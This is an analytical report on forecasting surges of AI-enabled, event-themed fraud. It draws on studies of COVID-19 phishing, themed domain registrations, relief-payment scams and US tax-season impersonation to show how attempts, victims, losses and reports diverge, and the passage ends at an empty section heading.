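# Forecasting surges of AI-enabled fraud around predictable events

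## How event-themed fraud works and what a forecast of it must say

Event-themed fraud uses a message, website or phone call that refers to a current event to seem timely and believable. Examples are a text about a tax refund in filing season, a fake donation page that goes up the day after a flood, and an online shop selling tournament tickets it does not have. The lure is the story the fraudster uses to make the recipient act. Many of these frauds are much older than generative AI and are types of phishing, in which a criminal poses as a trusted organisation to obtain passwords, card details or a payment. AI-enabled fraud is fraud in which generative AI writes the text, clones the voice, makes the image, builds the site or holds the conversation, whether or not it refers to an event.

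Criminals have used recurring events to commit fraud, both those with known dates, such as tax deadlines, elections and shopping seasons, and those without, such as storms and epidemics. They will probably do so again, so banks, phone companies and government agencies could in principle prepare. To do that, they need to know how this kind of fraud unfolds, which of its traces can be counted, and exactly what a forecaster is promising.

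### From theme to takedown

In *Characterizing the Landscape of COVID-19 Themed Cyberattacks and Defenses*, Pritom, Schweitzer and colleagues (2021) divided pandemic-themed attacks into stages. They intended the stages to apply to any "X-themed" attack, where X might be an election or a natural disaster. For fraud, the stages can be reduced to about five.

The fraudster first picks a theme and an audience, then sets up somewhere for victims to go: a phone line, a social media profile, or a web address resembling that of a charity or public agency. This often takes little work, because an attacker can change an existing phishing site to suit the new theme, as Pritom and colleagues note, and criminals sell ready-made phishing kits to people with no technical knowledge. A sudden surge of flood-relief fraud may therefore be last month's parcel-delivery fraud with new wording, which generative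 AI makes even easier to produce.

Fraudsters then send messages by email, text, social media or phone. *Quantifying Psychological Sophistication of Malicious Emails* (Longtchi, Montañez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) describes four emails that were essentially identical except for the company the sender claimed to be, which suggests that senders work from templates. Some recipients type in their card details, pay a "fee" or a "fine", or move their savings on the advice of a caller who claims to be protecting them. The fraudsters then spend the money, or use or sell the stolen logins.

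Eventually email filters start to catch the message, browsers show a warning, and the web host takes the site down. How long this takes matters a great deal for forecasting, and the best measurement of it is old. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) followed phishing sites that imitated one large financial company from October 2018 to September 2019. On average, 21 hours passed between the first victim's visit and the last. Anti-phishing organisations detected the attack about nine hours in, and browser warnings took roughly another seven hours to reach their peak. Well over a third of the victims' visits came after detection. The exact hours will have changed since then, but a defence that begins only after the first victim's visit will still be late, which is the main argument for forecasting.

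### Why events help the fraudster

A mass phishing message has to explain why a stranger is writing and why now. A current event provides both reasons. It may also come with a real deadline, so the fraudster doesn't have to invent urgency, which Longtchi and colleagues list among the standard techniques of malicious email.

Events also push people into dealings they have never had before. Someone applying for disaster relief for the first time does not know what a genuine letter from the relief agency looks like, or whether the agency ever sends texts. During the pandemic, Pritom and colleagues recorded scams of this kind that used fake relief payments and fake fines for breaking stay-at-home orders. Fraudsters also exploit generosity. A donor expects nothing in return, so may never discover the fraud, as a buyer eventually does when a product fails to arrive.

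Some events put more people online. Houtti, Roy and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Scam Exposure, Victimization, Types, Vectors, and Reporting*, cite earlier research in which more online activity, such as shopping, enlarges the pool of possible targets. This applies to a shopping season whether or not the fraudulent message mentions the season.

However, it is easy to overstate the role of events. Longtchi and colleagues had four graders score 1,036 malicious emails, and references to current events were less common than eye-catching design, impersonation, urgency, incentives or classic persuasion. The use of event references followed no pattern across the sampled years between 2006 and 2021, and senders drew on happy occasions like Christmas as readily as on floods and wars. Fraud runs all year, and an event may add to it or may only change its theme. Themed messages could triple without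 any change in the total, so a forecaster has to specify whether the forecast is for themed messages or for all fraud.

### Attempts, victims, losses and reports

A "surge in fraud" can mean more attempts (messages sent, calls made, sites put up), more people deceived, more money lost, or more reports to the authorities, and any of these can rise without the others.

The number of fraud attempts is a poor guide to the number of victims, and there is no fixed rate for converting one into the other. Oest and colleagues found that the largest tenth of phishing attacks accounted for 89% of the people targeted, so a count of phishing sites gives small and large attacks the same weight. Houtti and colleagues surveyed 8,369 people in 12 countries and found no correlation between how many people in a country had encountered a scam and what share of those people lost money (ρ = 0.04).

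Many fraud victims also lose no money or get it all back. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS), in *Fraud and computer misuse in England and Wales* (2026), estimated 4.2 million fraud incidents in its household survey for the year ending March 2025. About 3 million involved a loss, and in 2.1 million of those the victim got all the money back. In 79% of incidents the victim had no contact with the offender, so national fraud totals consist largely of cases, such as card misuse, in which the victim recalls no lure. A large rise in event-themed fraud could therefore go unnoticed in these totals.

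Reports are the easiest of the four to obtain and the hardest to interpret. *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) estimates that 4.8% of US victims complained to a government agency or the Better Business Bureau, a non-profit that handles complaints about companies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, received reports of about $16 billion in losses for 2025, but it estimated that the real cost in 2024, including unreported fraud, was as high as $195.9 billion (The Spokesman-Review, *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*). Report counts also mix attempts and losses in unknown proportions, because many people who report have lost nothing. *FTC Reports Record Fraud Losses, Warns of Bank Imposter Scams* (PaymentsJournal) puts that share at around 80% of the roughly one million people who reported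 an imposter scam.

The blend can mislead about direction as well as size. In the first half of 2025, Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre (2025) received 24% fewer scam reports than a year earlier, while reported losses rose by 26%. In England and Wales, the ONS survey estimate of fraud rose by 31% in the year ending March 2025, while offences recorded by Action Fraud, then the national reporting service, fell by 4%. A forecast of "more fraud" in either place could have been judged right or wrong, depending on the measure.

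### How publicity raises reports

The number of reports equals the number of incidents multiplied by the share that people report. If 10,000 incidents occur in each of two weeks, and a televised warning raises the share reported from 5% to 8% in the second, reports rise from 500 to 800 with no additional fraud (the numbers are illustrative).

Something like this happened in Australia in March 2007, when consumer agencies ran a month-long awareness campaign. Smith and Akman (2007), in *Evaluating the Australasian Consumer Fraud Awareness Month, 2007*, found that calls to the competition regulator's complaints line rose by about 115% compared with the two previous months, and that visits to its scam-advice website peaked on the days when agencies issued media releases. Nobody measured fraud itself that month, but it is unlikely to have doubled just when the campaign ran.

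The design of a form can do the same. *Amplifying Consumers' Voice* (Grosz and Raval, 2024) found that completed online complaints to the FTC jumped by 28% within a month after the agency simplified its online form in October 2020. The number of people visiting the site had not risen, but more of them finished the form. Counting only complaints with a financial loss would not have removed the distortion, because their share of the total stayed the same. Phone complaints, which the redesign did not affect, showed no such jump. Comparing a changed reporting channel with an unchanged one is one of the few easy checks a forecaster has.

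Changes in reporting also affect British fraud figures. *Crime in England and Wales* (ONS, October 2026) reports an 11% rise in fraud for the year ending June 2026, based on survey data. Direct reports to Report Fraud, the service that replaced Action Fraud in December 2025, rose by 15%, partly because the new system works better. Reports through the banking trade body UK Finance rose by 79%, mainly because its members participated more.

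This difficulty is acute for event-themed fraud because agencies time their warnings to events. They warn about tax scams in tax season and charity scams after a hurricane, so the publicity and the suspected surge arrive in the same week. Events may also suppress reports, since a family that has just lost its house faces the usual obstacles to reporting and has less time to deal with them. *Understanding Human and Interface Design Factors in Canadian Cybercrime Reporting* (2026) lists these obstacles, which include uncertainty about what counts as a crime, confusion over which agency to contact, and doubt that anything will come of a report.

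Household surveys avoid the problem because they also count incidents that nobody reported, but they are far too slow. The ONS interviews for the year ending June 2026 covered crimes over almost two years, from July 2024 to May 2026, so they can establish a trend but cannot isolate the week after a storm. To isolate that week, a forecaster needs counts that do not depend on a victim filling in a form, such as blocked messages or stopped payments.

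### What a forecaster can be asked

A bank deciding how many fraud staff to schedule needs to know whether fraud will surge, when, and by how much. A charity regulator cares most about the theme of the fraud. A phone company needs to know the channel, because text-message filters don't stop calls or email. Policymakers increasingly ask how much of the fraud will use AI. That is the hardest of these questions to answer, even afterwards, because the recipient of a well-written message usually can't tell whether AI wrote it.

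What a forecast can say depends on whether the event is scheduled. The date of an election or a filing deadline is known well in advance, so the timing of the fraud is largely settled, and the forecaster is mainly uncertain about its size and the particular lure. For unscheduled events, such as wildfires, epidemics and hurricanes, the timing is much harder to predict. A forecaster can say months ahead that a major hurricane will attract fake charities, but can say almost nothing about which week. The forecaster can still make a conditional forecast, such as expecting donation fraud within a given number of days if a storm of a given size hits a populated coast. Some cases fall in between. Hurricanes have a season, and a government can complicate a scheduled tax deadline by announcing a new rebate a month before it.

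This hypothetical forecast could later be checked: "In the two weeks before the filing deadline, blocked text messages that mention tax refunds will reach three to four times their February average, with 80% probability." It gives a quantity, a period, a comparison and a probability. "Expect scammers to exploit tax season" gives none of these, so it could not be proved wrong.

### Terms for judging a forecast

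Several terms below apply to themed domains, which are newly registered web addresses, fraudulent or not, that contain words linked to an event.

| Term | Meaning | Illustrative example |
|---|---|---|
| Surge ratio | Activity during the event window divided by activity in a comparable ordinary period | 900 reports in the event week, 300 in an ordinary week: ratio of 3 |
| Lead time | Interval between a warning signal and the fraud it warns of | Themed domains jump on 1 March, fraudulent texts on 11 March: 10 days |
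| Base rate | Share of all cases that turn out to be fraudulent | 200 fraudulent sites among 10,000 themed domains: 2% |
| Precision | Share of alarms that are right | 400 alarms, 100 of them right: 25% |
| Recall | Share of real cases that raise an alarm | 100 of the 200 fraudulent sites raise an alarm: 50% |
| Baseline forecast | Simplest prediction, which a better method must beat | Last year's week had 800 reports, so predict 800; if 1,000 arrive, a model that predicted 950 wins |

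The surge ratio depends heavily on its denominator. No frauds mention a named storm before it exists, so the ratio for that theme is infinite or meaningless. A ratio for all donation fraud, or for all fraud in the affected region, is smaller but more useful. The ordinary period used as the baseline also has to be comparable. A week in December should be compared with another December week, or at least adjusted for the volume of shopping.

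A filter's precision, the share of flagged sites that are fraudulent, depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all themed domains that are fraudulent. To illustrate, suppose a filter catches 90% of fraudulent sites and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Among 10,000 themed domains with a base rate of 2%, it correctly flags 180 and wrongly flags 490, so its precision is 27%. At a base rate of 20%, the same filter's precision is 82%. With recall r, false-alarm rate f and base rate b, precision equals rb / (rb + f(1 − b)). After a disaster, volunteers, insurers, local newspapers and genuine charities may all register domains containing the same words, so the number of themed domains can rise sharply while the base rate falls.

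Recall is harder to measure because it requires counting the frauds that nobody caught. Even with traffic data from inside the impersonated company, Oest and colleagues saw only 39% of the phishing hosts already known to target it.

Baselines differ by type of event. For a tax deadline, last year's figure for the same week already reflects the season, and an elaborate model may struggle to improve on it. Wildfires don't follow a fixed calendar, so the baseline has to be either the average fraud around earlier fires or the assumption that next week will look like this one, though that assumption is wrong when a fire starts.

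## COVID-19 in 2020: what surged and what did not

The first months of the COVID-19 pandemic left one of the fullest records of fraud around an unscheduled event. The record predates ChatGPT by more than two years, so it describes event-themed fraud before criminals had generative AI to write it. New web addresses that mentioned the virus increased almost fifty-fold, and the number of people who fell for phishing at one large company doubled, but hardly any of that phishing mentioned the virus.

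### Twice the victims, hardly any themed phishing

Bitaab, Cho and colleagues (2021), in *Scam Pandemic*, combined several kinds of data from January to April 2020. They collected 467,323 new domain names containing words such as "covid" or "coronavirus", the source code of 49,306 phishing sites, and the phishing addresses received by two clearing houses, the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG) and OpenPhish. A large unnamed financial company shared 387,251 phishing emails that users had reported to it, along with signs of victims in its own web traffic. Fake pages often load images from the real company's site or send the victim there afterwards, so the company can detect visits to them.

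Before March, people registered an average of 155 themed domains a day. In March and April the average was 7,453, a surge ratio of about 48. The number of phishing hostnames reaching the two clearing houses did not rise significantly, but the financial company had 2.207 times as many phishing victims in March, and 1.706 times as many in April, as it had in February. The ratios against January, when holiday shopping usually brings the company extra phishing, are almost the same (2.165 and 1.674), so an unusually quiet February does not explain the increase.

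Probably very few of these victims encountered a coronavirus lure. Only 0.51% of the phishing websites in the company's data had content about the pandemic. Only 0.02% of the emails, fewer than a hundred messages, mentioned it in the subject line or text, and 0.43% had a related word in the sender's address. The themed sites could have drawn more than their share of victims, but Bitaab and colleagues judged them negligible beside ordinary impersonation of the brand. They reasonably caution that the company's industry may skew this result. A parcel firm or a health agency might have seen many more pandemic lures than a financial company did.

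### Why more people fell for ordinary phishing

The number of victims could double without any extra sites if criminals sent more messages for each site, more people were online to read them, or more readers believed them.

Bitaab and colleagues mainly favour the view that criminals sent more spam to a larger online population. They also suggest that the emails played on people's fears about the pandemic, but that is hard to reconcile with how rarely they mentioned it. A keyword search would miss an email that referred only to "the current situation", so the true share may be higher than 0.02%, but it would have to be more than a thousand times higher to explain the doubling.

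The evidence for more spam is mixed. Users reported "1.06 times more" phishing emails to the company in March than in February, and 2.64 times more in April. The March figure could mean a 6% rise or a doubling. Either way, reports were highest in April, when the number of victims was already falling. Publicity may have contributed to the high number of reports that month.

The best evidence that fraudsters had a larger audience comes from Britain. Johnson and Nikolovska (2022), in *The Effect of COVID-19 Restrictions on Routine Activities and Online Crime*, analysed monthly reports to Action Fraud from January 2014 to August 2021. Reports of online shopping fraud averaged 3,911 a month before the pandemic and 7,859 during it. Some of that increase was long-term growth, so they tested whether month-to-month changes in fraud followed changes in behaviour, after allowing for the season and lockdown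 rules. Shopping fraud rose in months when online sales rose and fewer people used stations, and it fell as life returned to normal. Doorstep fraud, in which a bogus trader calls in person, did the opposite. If people had just become more willing to report fraud, both kinds should have risen.

The exposure explanation does not fit every case. Reports of hacked accounts rose as people travelled less, but Johnson and Nikolovska found no significant link with online sales. *Offline crime bounces back to pre-COVID levels, cyber stays high* found that fraud and cybercrime in Northern Ireland rose strikingly from March 2020. However, both had been growing steadily since 2015, and the lockdowns themselves mostly had no statistically significant effect. Johnson and Nikolovska argue that such an on-off lockdown variable is too crude, because a lockdown changed people's habits more in some weeks than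 in others. Nobody has run their test on the American company's phishing victims, so exposure is still only the most likely explanation there.

Microsoft reported in *Exploiting a crisis* (June 2020) that attacks with a COVID-19 theme increased eleven-fold in the week after 11 February, when the World Health Organization (WHO) named the disease, and peaked in the first two weeks of March. They still made up less than 2% of the attacks Microsoft saw in a month, and worldwide malware detections did not change much. Known criminal groups had put new lures on existing malware, and Microsoft concluded that the themed attacks had largely replaced other attacks.

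A forecast based on theme can therefore be correct but of little use. In February 2020 a bank could have correctly predicted a wave of coronavirus phishing, which rose from almost none to some. But if the bank had built its defences around pandemic words, and its attackers had behaved like those in Bitaab and colleagues' data, it would have caught about one phishing site in 200. It would have been more useful to forecast that ordinary phishing would claim more victims because customers were at home and online. The bank could have acted on that forecast without a list of keywords.

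### What people did with the themed domains

The number of COVID-themed domains rose nearly fifty-fold, but most of them were unrelated to phishing. Four research teams counted these domains, and their estimates of how many were malicious differ widely.

Lloyd (2021), in *Registrations Related to COVID-19*, reported 18 months of monitoring by ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names. ICANN searched new registrations under generic endings such as .com for pandemic terms, extending and translating its list as the language changed, and found 323,956 matches between January 2020 and August 2021. Kawaoka, Chiba and colleagues (2021), in *A First Look at COVID-19 Domain Names*, searched only for "covid" and "corona" and found 166,825 matches between late December 2019 and September 2020. Pritom, Schweitzer and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Driven Characterization and Detection of COVID-19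 Themed Malicious Websites*, started from lists published by two security companies.

| Study | What it judged | Share malicious | What counted as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitaab and colleagues | 467,323 themed domains, January to April 2020 | 0.22% | On at least one of four blocklists |
| Lloyd | 210,939 themed domains, May 2020 to August 2021 | 1.8% to 6.1% | Reports of phishing or malware: strong evidence for the lower figure, any single report for the higher |
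| Kawaoka and colleagues | 10,000 working websites on themed domains | 3.6% | Flagged by two or more online virus scanners |
| Pritom and colleagues | 221,921 themed websites, February to mid-May 2020 | 100% | On either company's list |

Much of the disagreement comes from different denominators. Kawaoka and colleagues sampled only domains with a working website, which fewer than half of their domains had. If the rest were harmless, their 3.6% of working sites would be about 1.7% of all registrations, almost exactly Lloyd's lower figure. The 0.22% in *Scam Pandemic* is much smaller partly because it counts only domains that were on a blocklist by the time of the study, and partly because its pool of domains was so large. Lloyd's project found only a quarter as many for the same four months, about 113,000.

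Pritom and colleagues treated every site on the two lists as malicious, whereas Bitaab and colleagues, who also used domains from one of the companies, DomainTools, treated them only as COVID-themed. Pritom and colleagues then trained software to separate the listed sites from 250,000 of the world's most popular websites, with 98% accuracy. The most useful clue was the domain's age, so the software had largely learned to tell new sites from established ones. It would probably do much worse at telling a fraudulent new mask shop from an honest one, which is what a forecaster needs.

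Automated checks also produced false alarms. At least one scanner flagged 6,362 of Kawaoka and colleagues' 10,000 sites, but a single scanner was responsible for 6,256 of those, and the researchers suspected that it was reacting to the keywords themselves. Lloyd found a similar case in February 2021, when someone registered about 110 domains a day for two days by joining "myvaccine" to the names of US states. A third party flagged them, probably because of the pattern, but Lloyd found only parked pages, placeholders with no real content. Because so few of the themed domains were fraudulent, most alarms based on keywords or naming patterns would be false.

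None of these counts shows how many themed domains hosted shopping or donation scams. Lloyd's project excluded scams by design, so nobody checked whether sites selling face masks delivered them. Bitaab and colleagues found that 99.6% of their domains were on neither a blocklist nor a list of known legitimate sites. They argue that many of these were fake shops and similar frauds, and they did find fake mask shops and a bogus donation page that stole card details, but a domain's absence from both lists is little evidence of what it was.

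Kawaoka and colleagues' sample suggests that many were empty or harmless. About 58% of the working sites were empty, broken, parked or showing a default page. Three people then sorted 1,000 sites with real content by hand. About 70% of these related to COVID-19, and most of those offered health information. But the sorters judged the sites by what each page displayed. They found 109 sites that sold products and, as in Lloyd's project, nobody placed an order.

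Pandemic-themed phishing also used older domains. Between January and April 2020, people reported 198 domains with pandemic-related phishing addresses to the APWG. Of these, 44% had existed before 2020, so even perfect monitoring of new registrations would have missed them.

### How late the blocklists and warnings were

The blocklists took days to add the themed domains, which was too slow. On average, the APWG's list added 110 of the domains in *Scam Pandemic* 3.6 days after registration, and OpenPhish's added 72 after 4.8 days. The average attack in Oest and colleagues' data would have ended by then, although criminals may leave a domain unused for days after registering it.

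The averages probably make the blocklists look better than they were. They include only domains that someone had caught by the end of the study, so they leave out a domain registered in April and listed in June. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) found a median delay of 16.3 days for domains that criminals had registered and 86 days for legitimate domains that they had hacked, with some delays of more than a year.

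Official warnings began early, but most came late. News reports mentioned coronavirus scams from 30 January, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, issued a warning on 4 February. The FTC was also warning consumers that month, according to its *Protecting Consumers During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021), and several more departments followed in early March. The main increase in US government announcements came only after the number of victims had peaked in March. The warnings also focused on slightly the wrong subject, since a notice about coronavirus scams does little to prepare someone for a fake bank login page that never mentions the virus.

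### Did registrations come before the pandemic?

Domain registrations might serve as a leading indicator if criminals and speculators register names before an event reaches its height. Kawaoka and colleagues found that registrations of COVID-19 domains peaked around March 2020, about a month before the April wave of infections. In Britain and Sweden, too, registrations tended to rise before local cases did. The researchers inferred that people had anticipated demand for such names.

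Infections are the wrong comparison, however. Confirmed cases were still rising worldwide in October 2020, so the April date is not really a peak, and people were reading about the virus long before it reached their own town. Registrations surged after the worst of the news had started but before the worst of the illness. The WHO declared a global health emergency on 30 January and a pandemic on 11 March. Registrations in Bitaab and colleagues' data began to climb steeply in early March. The two company lists that Pritom and colleagues used peaked on 20 and 25 March, and Lloyd's daily count peaked on 4 April.

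Lloyd compared how popular three terms were in domain names and in Google searches and reported similar patterns, but did not calculate whether one led the other. The search figures are weekly, so a lead of a few days could go unnoticed, but a lead of a month would be hard to miss.

The word "vaccine" makes a cleaner test because it became news on a known date. Drug companies announced successful trials in November 2020, and registrations of domain names containing the word began to grow that month. They dipped around Christmas and peaked in mid-January 2021, when several countries were already vaccinating people. Scams also followed the news. In late November, AARP, an American organisation for older people, noted in *Beware of Robocalls, Texts and Emails Promising COVID-19 Cures or Stimulus Payments* that fraudsters had stepped up their efforts after the reports of progress.

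Some attacks also came before the themed domains. The themed attacks that Microsoft tracked had peaked by mid-March, before registrations peaked in any of the dated counts. The financial company's surge in victims began in late March, about three weeks after the jump in domains. But nearly all of those victims landed on sites with no pandemic content, so the domains could not have caused the surge. Both increases were probably responses to the outbreak, which a forecaster could have followed in the news.

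Registrations also declined faster than the pandemic did. Lloyd counted 88,537 in April 2020, 50,389 in May and 23,952 in June, and described the level after three months as near background. That description overstates the decline, because there were still 26,652 registrations in July 2020, more than four times the 5,979 in July 2021.

### Relief payments and government announcements

Governments' responses to a pandemic follow a timetable, even though the pandemic itself does not. In *Cyber Security in the Age of COVID-19*, Lallie, Shepherd and colleagues (2020) built a timeline of 43 pandemic-related attacks from news stories, company blogs and social media. For Britain, they matched government announcements with the scams that appeared to exploit them.

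| Announcement (2020) | Scam | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Budget support measures, 11 March | Texts offering a relief payment, 20 March | 9 days |
| Food vouchers in place of free school meals, 19 March | Texts asking parents for bank details, 24 March | 5 days |
| Lockdown, with fines for breaches, 23 March | Texts demanding payment of a fine, 25 or 27 March | 2 or 4 days |
| Hardship fund to cut council tax, 24 March | Messages offering a council-tax rebate, 15 May | 52 days |
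| Job retention scheme, 17 April | Emails offering a job retention payment, 19 April | 2 days |

They give two different dates for the message about lockdown fines. The gap for the job retention scheme depends even more on the choice of date. The government first announced it on 20 March and extended it on 17 April, so the gap could equally be 30 days.

Lallie and colleagues rightly call the link between announcements and scams "loose". Some scams came before the announcements, such as the tax-rebate phishing that circulated before the budget because the press had been discussing a rebate. Others, including a £250 "goodwill payment" and several supermarket vouchers, matched no announcement. Johnson and Nikolovska object that the timeline includes no statistical test and that media reports give an incomplete picture.

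Another problem is that searching backwards from known scams will usually turn up an earlier announcement, because the British government was announcing something every few days. A forecaster needs to know what share of announcements were followed by a scam, and nobody has counted the announcements that fraudsters ignored. Still, the examples support a modest forecast that when a government offers the public money, fraudulent messages about it are likely to appear, sometimes within days. The government should therefore tell people in the announcement itself how it will and will not contact them. Lallie and colleagues make a similar recommendation.

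American relief payments followed this pattern. The US government sent "stimulus" money by bank transfer and paper cheque, and it reached people at different times, so those still waiting had reason to look for news. Bitaab and colleagues found fake Internal Revenue Service (IRS) pages that exploited this. One asked for Social Security numbers, supposedly to process the payment, and another stole logins for the file-storage service Dropbox.

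Lloyd found sets of relief-payment pages that differed only in country and currency, so one fraudster could reuse the same work wherever a government was paying. The wording was often poor. The sender of one British relief scam wrote "relieve" instead of "relief", a mistake that generative AI would now remove.

Some lures came by post rather than through a fake website. The FTC's *Stopping COVID-19 Fraud and Price Gouging* (2022) described a company that posted mock stimulus cheques to people to draw them to car sales. The Congressional Research Service's *Tabulating COVID-19-Related Fraud and Financial Loss* (2021) noted that a new round of payments in March 2021 brought fresh warnings. Criminals also used stolen identities to claim unemployment benefit and other relief. They deceived the government in those cases, and the person whose name they used may never have seen a message.

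It is less clear that relief payments drove complaint numbers. Axios' *Scammers have stolen over $130 million in coronavirus-related schemes* (2020) linked a May 2020 peak in FTC complaints to the first stimulus payments, though the IRS had begun sending them in April. The consumer group U.S. PIRG dated the peak to 27 May, during a relative lull in infections. Undelivered goods may explain the timing better. The FTC found that shopping-fraud reports from people aged 60 and over rose sharply that spring, when sellers failed to deliver masks and other scarce items. Buyers who ordered masks in April may not have complained until late May.

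### Was the threat overblown?

In 2020, some security researchers thought fears of pandemic-themed phishing were largely overblown. In Dark Reading's *Coronavirus-Themed Phishing Fears Largely Overblown, Researchers Say* (2020), the security company Lastline reported that 84% of newly registered pandemic domains had no content and only 2.4% were phishing sites. About 14% led to questionable pages, such as those selling counterfeit goods. Lastline also found nearly 300,000 phishing addresses on such domains, and all but 795 belonged to campaigns older than the pandemic. Those 795 came from four newer campaigns.

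The sceptics were right about phishing websites, and *Scam Pandemic* and Microsoft's figures support them. Lastline also found that phishing overall had roughly doubled by April, with the same banks as the main targets. It argued that criminals wanted the same passwords as before, so they had no reason to redesign their fake login pages.

Estimates of how many of the emails leading people to those pages were about the virus differ widely. Google said in April 2020 that about 18 million of the roughly 100 million spam messages it blocked each day related to the virus, or 18%, while Bitaab and colleagues found 0.02%. Google counted messages of every kind, whereas Bitaab and colleagues used reports from users of one financial company, where the obvious lure is a problem with an account. Neither figure represents email in general. A forecast of themed messages has to specify whose messages it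 covers, because two honest observers could differ by a factor of hundreds.

Phishing was also not the main way people lost money in the pandemic. Through the end of March 2020, the FTC counted 1,361 fraud reports about travel and 860 about online shopping, but only 221 about government impostors. A year later, travel and shopping were still the largest categories, according to the Congressional Research Service. Some of these reports were disputes over refunds for cancelled trips, which are fraud only in a loose sense. Fortune (2020) reported that by August 2020 phone calls, which a count of domains would miss, were the most common method in the FTC's pandemic reports, while email caused the largest losses.

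Reported losses kept growing after registrations had collapsed. They were $5.85 million at the end of March 2020, $399 million by 7 April 2021 and $674 million by late January 2022, when the FTC had 292,000 pandemic-related fraud reports. AARP later reported a total of $778 million. The FTC finds these reports by searching for words such as "COVID", "stimulus" and "N95" (a type of mask), so its count misses victims who did not mention the pandemic and includes some who mentioned it only in passing.

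Pandemic-related reports made up about 6% of the 5.1 million fraud reports that Americans filed with the FTC in 2020 and 2021, and about 7% of the $9.3 billion in reported losses. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 791,790 complaints in 2020, up 69% from 467,361 in 2019. About 28,500 of the 2020 complaints related to COVID-19. Even if none of these would have happened without the pandemic, they account for less than 9% of the increase.

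## Tax season in the United States: a surge with a known date

Most Americans have to file an income tax return by 15 April, and employers and banks send them the forms they need in the weeks before. The timing of a rise in tax fraud should therefore be much easier to forecast than it was for pandemic fraud. A forecaster still needs to know whether the surge and its lures recur every year, and how large the surge is. Published evidence on the timing is fairly good, but evidence on the size is poor.

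### One season measured month by month

The best published evidence of a tax-season surge comes from BBB Scam Tracker, a website where the Better Business Bureau collects scam reports from the public. In *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios*, Ma, Yanai and colleagues (2026) gathered 177,989 of these reports from February 2024 to October 2025. They removed duplicates, complaints about matters such as undelivered purchases, and roughly the shortest fifth of the reports, which left 102,054. Reports of people posing as the IRS, the US tax agency, which they identified by keyword, rose sharply from January to April 2025 and peaked around the filing deadline.

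Ma and colleagues plot the trend but do not give monthly counts, so readers cannot calculate an exact surge ratio from the paper. Their data also cover only one complete filing season. Collection began in February 2024, partway through that year's season, and they do not say whether reports peaked that spring too.

The choice of reports may have changed the size of the peak. Someone who hung up on a recorded call probably has little to write, so removing short reports may have removed many failed attempts. Tax-season publicity may have added reports, but it is unlikely to explain the whole rise, since security companies also find tax lures in emails at that time of year, whether or not anyone reports them.

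Ma and colleagues grouped government impersonation with fake police officers and lawyers. This group had some of the highest numbers of reports but a relatively low median loss.

Figures from a debt-collection firm allow a rough estimate of the size of the surge. Kaplan Collection Agency's *Tax Scam Report 2025* (2025) gives an average of 227 tax-scam reports a month in 2024 and 368 a month in 2025, which it presents as a 62% increase. However, the 2025 average stops at 8 May, so it covers mostly tax season, while the 2024 average covers the whole year. If there was no underlying growth, reports from January to early May ran at about 2.5 times the rate for the rest of the year. If reports grew by 41%, as they had the year before, the ratio was about 1.25. The true ratio is probably between the two, which is a modest surge.

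### Does the peak come back every year?

Microsoft says that tax-themed email campaigns visibly increase every year as the deadline approaches. Its evidence for 2026 consists of individual campaigns, without monthly totals. The largest reached more than 29,000 people at 10,000 organisations on 10 February. Proofpoint, an email-security company, counted over a hundred tax-themed campaigns in the early months of 2026 in its *Security brief* (2026). It also expects such campaigns every year, but gives no figure for earlier years. The campaigns it counted ranged from a handful of messages to tens of thousands, so the number of campaigns is a poor guide to the number of recipients.

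The security-training company Hoxhunt, however, found that phishing campaigns impersonating the tax authorities at US workplaces rose by over 400% in spring 2026 compared with the previous two years (Baker, 2026, *Unprecedented 400% US Tax Phishing Campaign Surge*). Earlier springs had no comparable spike. The analysis used suspicious emails reported by the company's more than four million users, who are mostly employees of its customers.

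Phishing of all kinds against US employees rose by 147% that spring, to about two and a half times its earlier level. The fivefold increase in tax lures therefore combines this general rise with a rough doubling of their share of all phishing. The fivefold figure is also not a surge ratio, because it compares one spring with the previous two years rather than with an ordinary period in the same year.

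Both companies could be right. Hoxhunt counts only emails that got past a filter and that an employee then reported. Baker argues that many published seasonal spikes come from filter data, which also includes messages to personal email accounts. Fraudsters may have sent tax lures to the public every year but to workplaces in large numbers only in 2026. Hoxhunt sells training against such threats, so it benefits from announcing a new one. But it also reports almost no increase in workplace phishing around holidays, which makes its tax finding a little more credible.

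The disagreement matters to forecasters because a baseline forecast based on the previous two years would have been too low by a factor of about five at Hoxhunt's customers.

Government figures are no better for this purpose because most are annual and cover every agency that fraudsters impersonate. According to FBI figures reported by GovExec (2026), a news site for federal employees, complaints about people posing as government officials rose from about 17,300 in 2024 to nearly 32,500 in 2025. In the FTC's data, reported losses to such impostors also rose, from $789 million to about $920 million. The FTC (2026) recorded a 40% increase in reports of government impostors in 2025 and attributed it partly to texts about unpaid road tolls, which are unrelated to tax.

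A more promising quarterly figure comes from the *Quarterly Scam Report* of the Social Security Administration's inspector general, which notes a significant spike in the FTC's government-wide scam reports between January and March 2025. Ma and colleagues found IRS impersonation rising in the same quarter, but toll texts may also have contributed to the spike. ScamVerify, which runs a phone-number lookup service, says that March consistently has the most FTC complaints in all categories and attributes this to tax season. A peak in every category is weak evidence for a tax effect, because it could equally reflect the consumer-protection campaigns that agencies run in March.

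| Source | What it counts | Tax seasons covered | Evidence of a yearly peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Public reports of IRS impersonation | All of 2025, part of 2024 | A peak in 2025; no result given for 2024 |
| Baker | Tax phishing that employees reported | 2024 to 2026 | A spike in 2026 only |
| Microsoft | Selected email campaigns | 2026 in detail | Says there is an increase every year, without counts |
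| Proofpoint | Tax-themed email campaigns | 2026 | Expects them annually; gives one total |
| Kaplan Collection Agency | Tax-scam reports | 2020 to early May 2025 | Yearly averages only |
| GovExec, from FBI data | Complaints about all government impostors | 2024 and 2025 | None, because the totals are annual |

### Arrests and takedowns can outweigh the season

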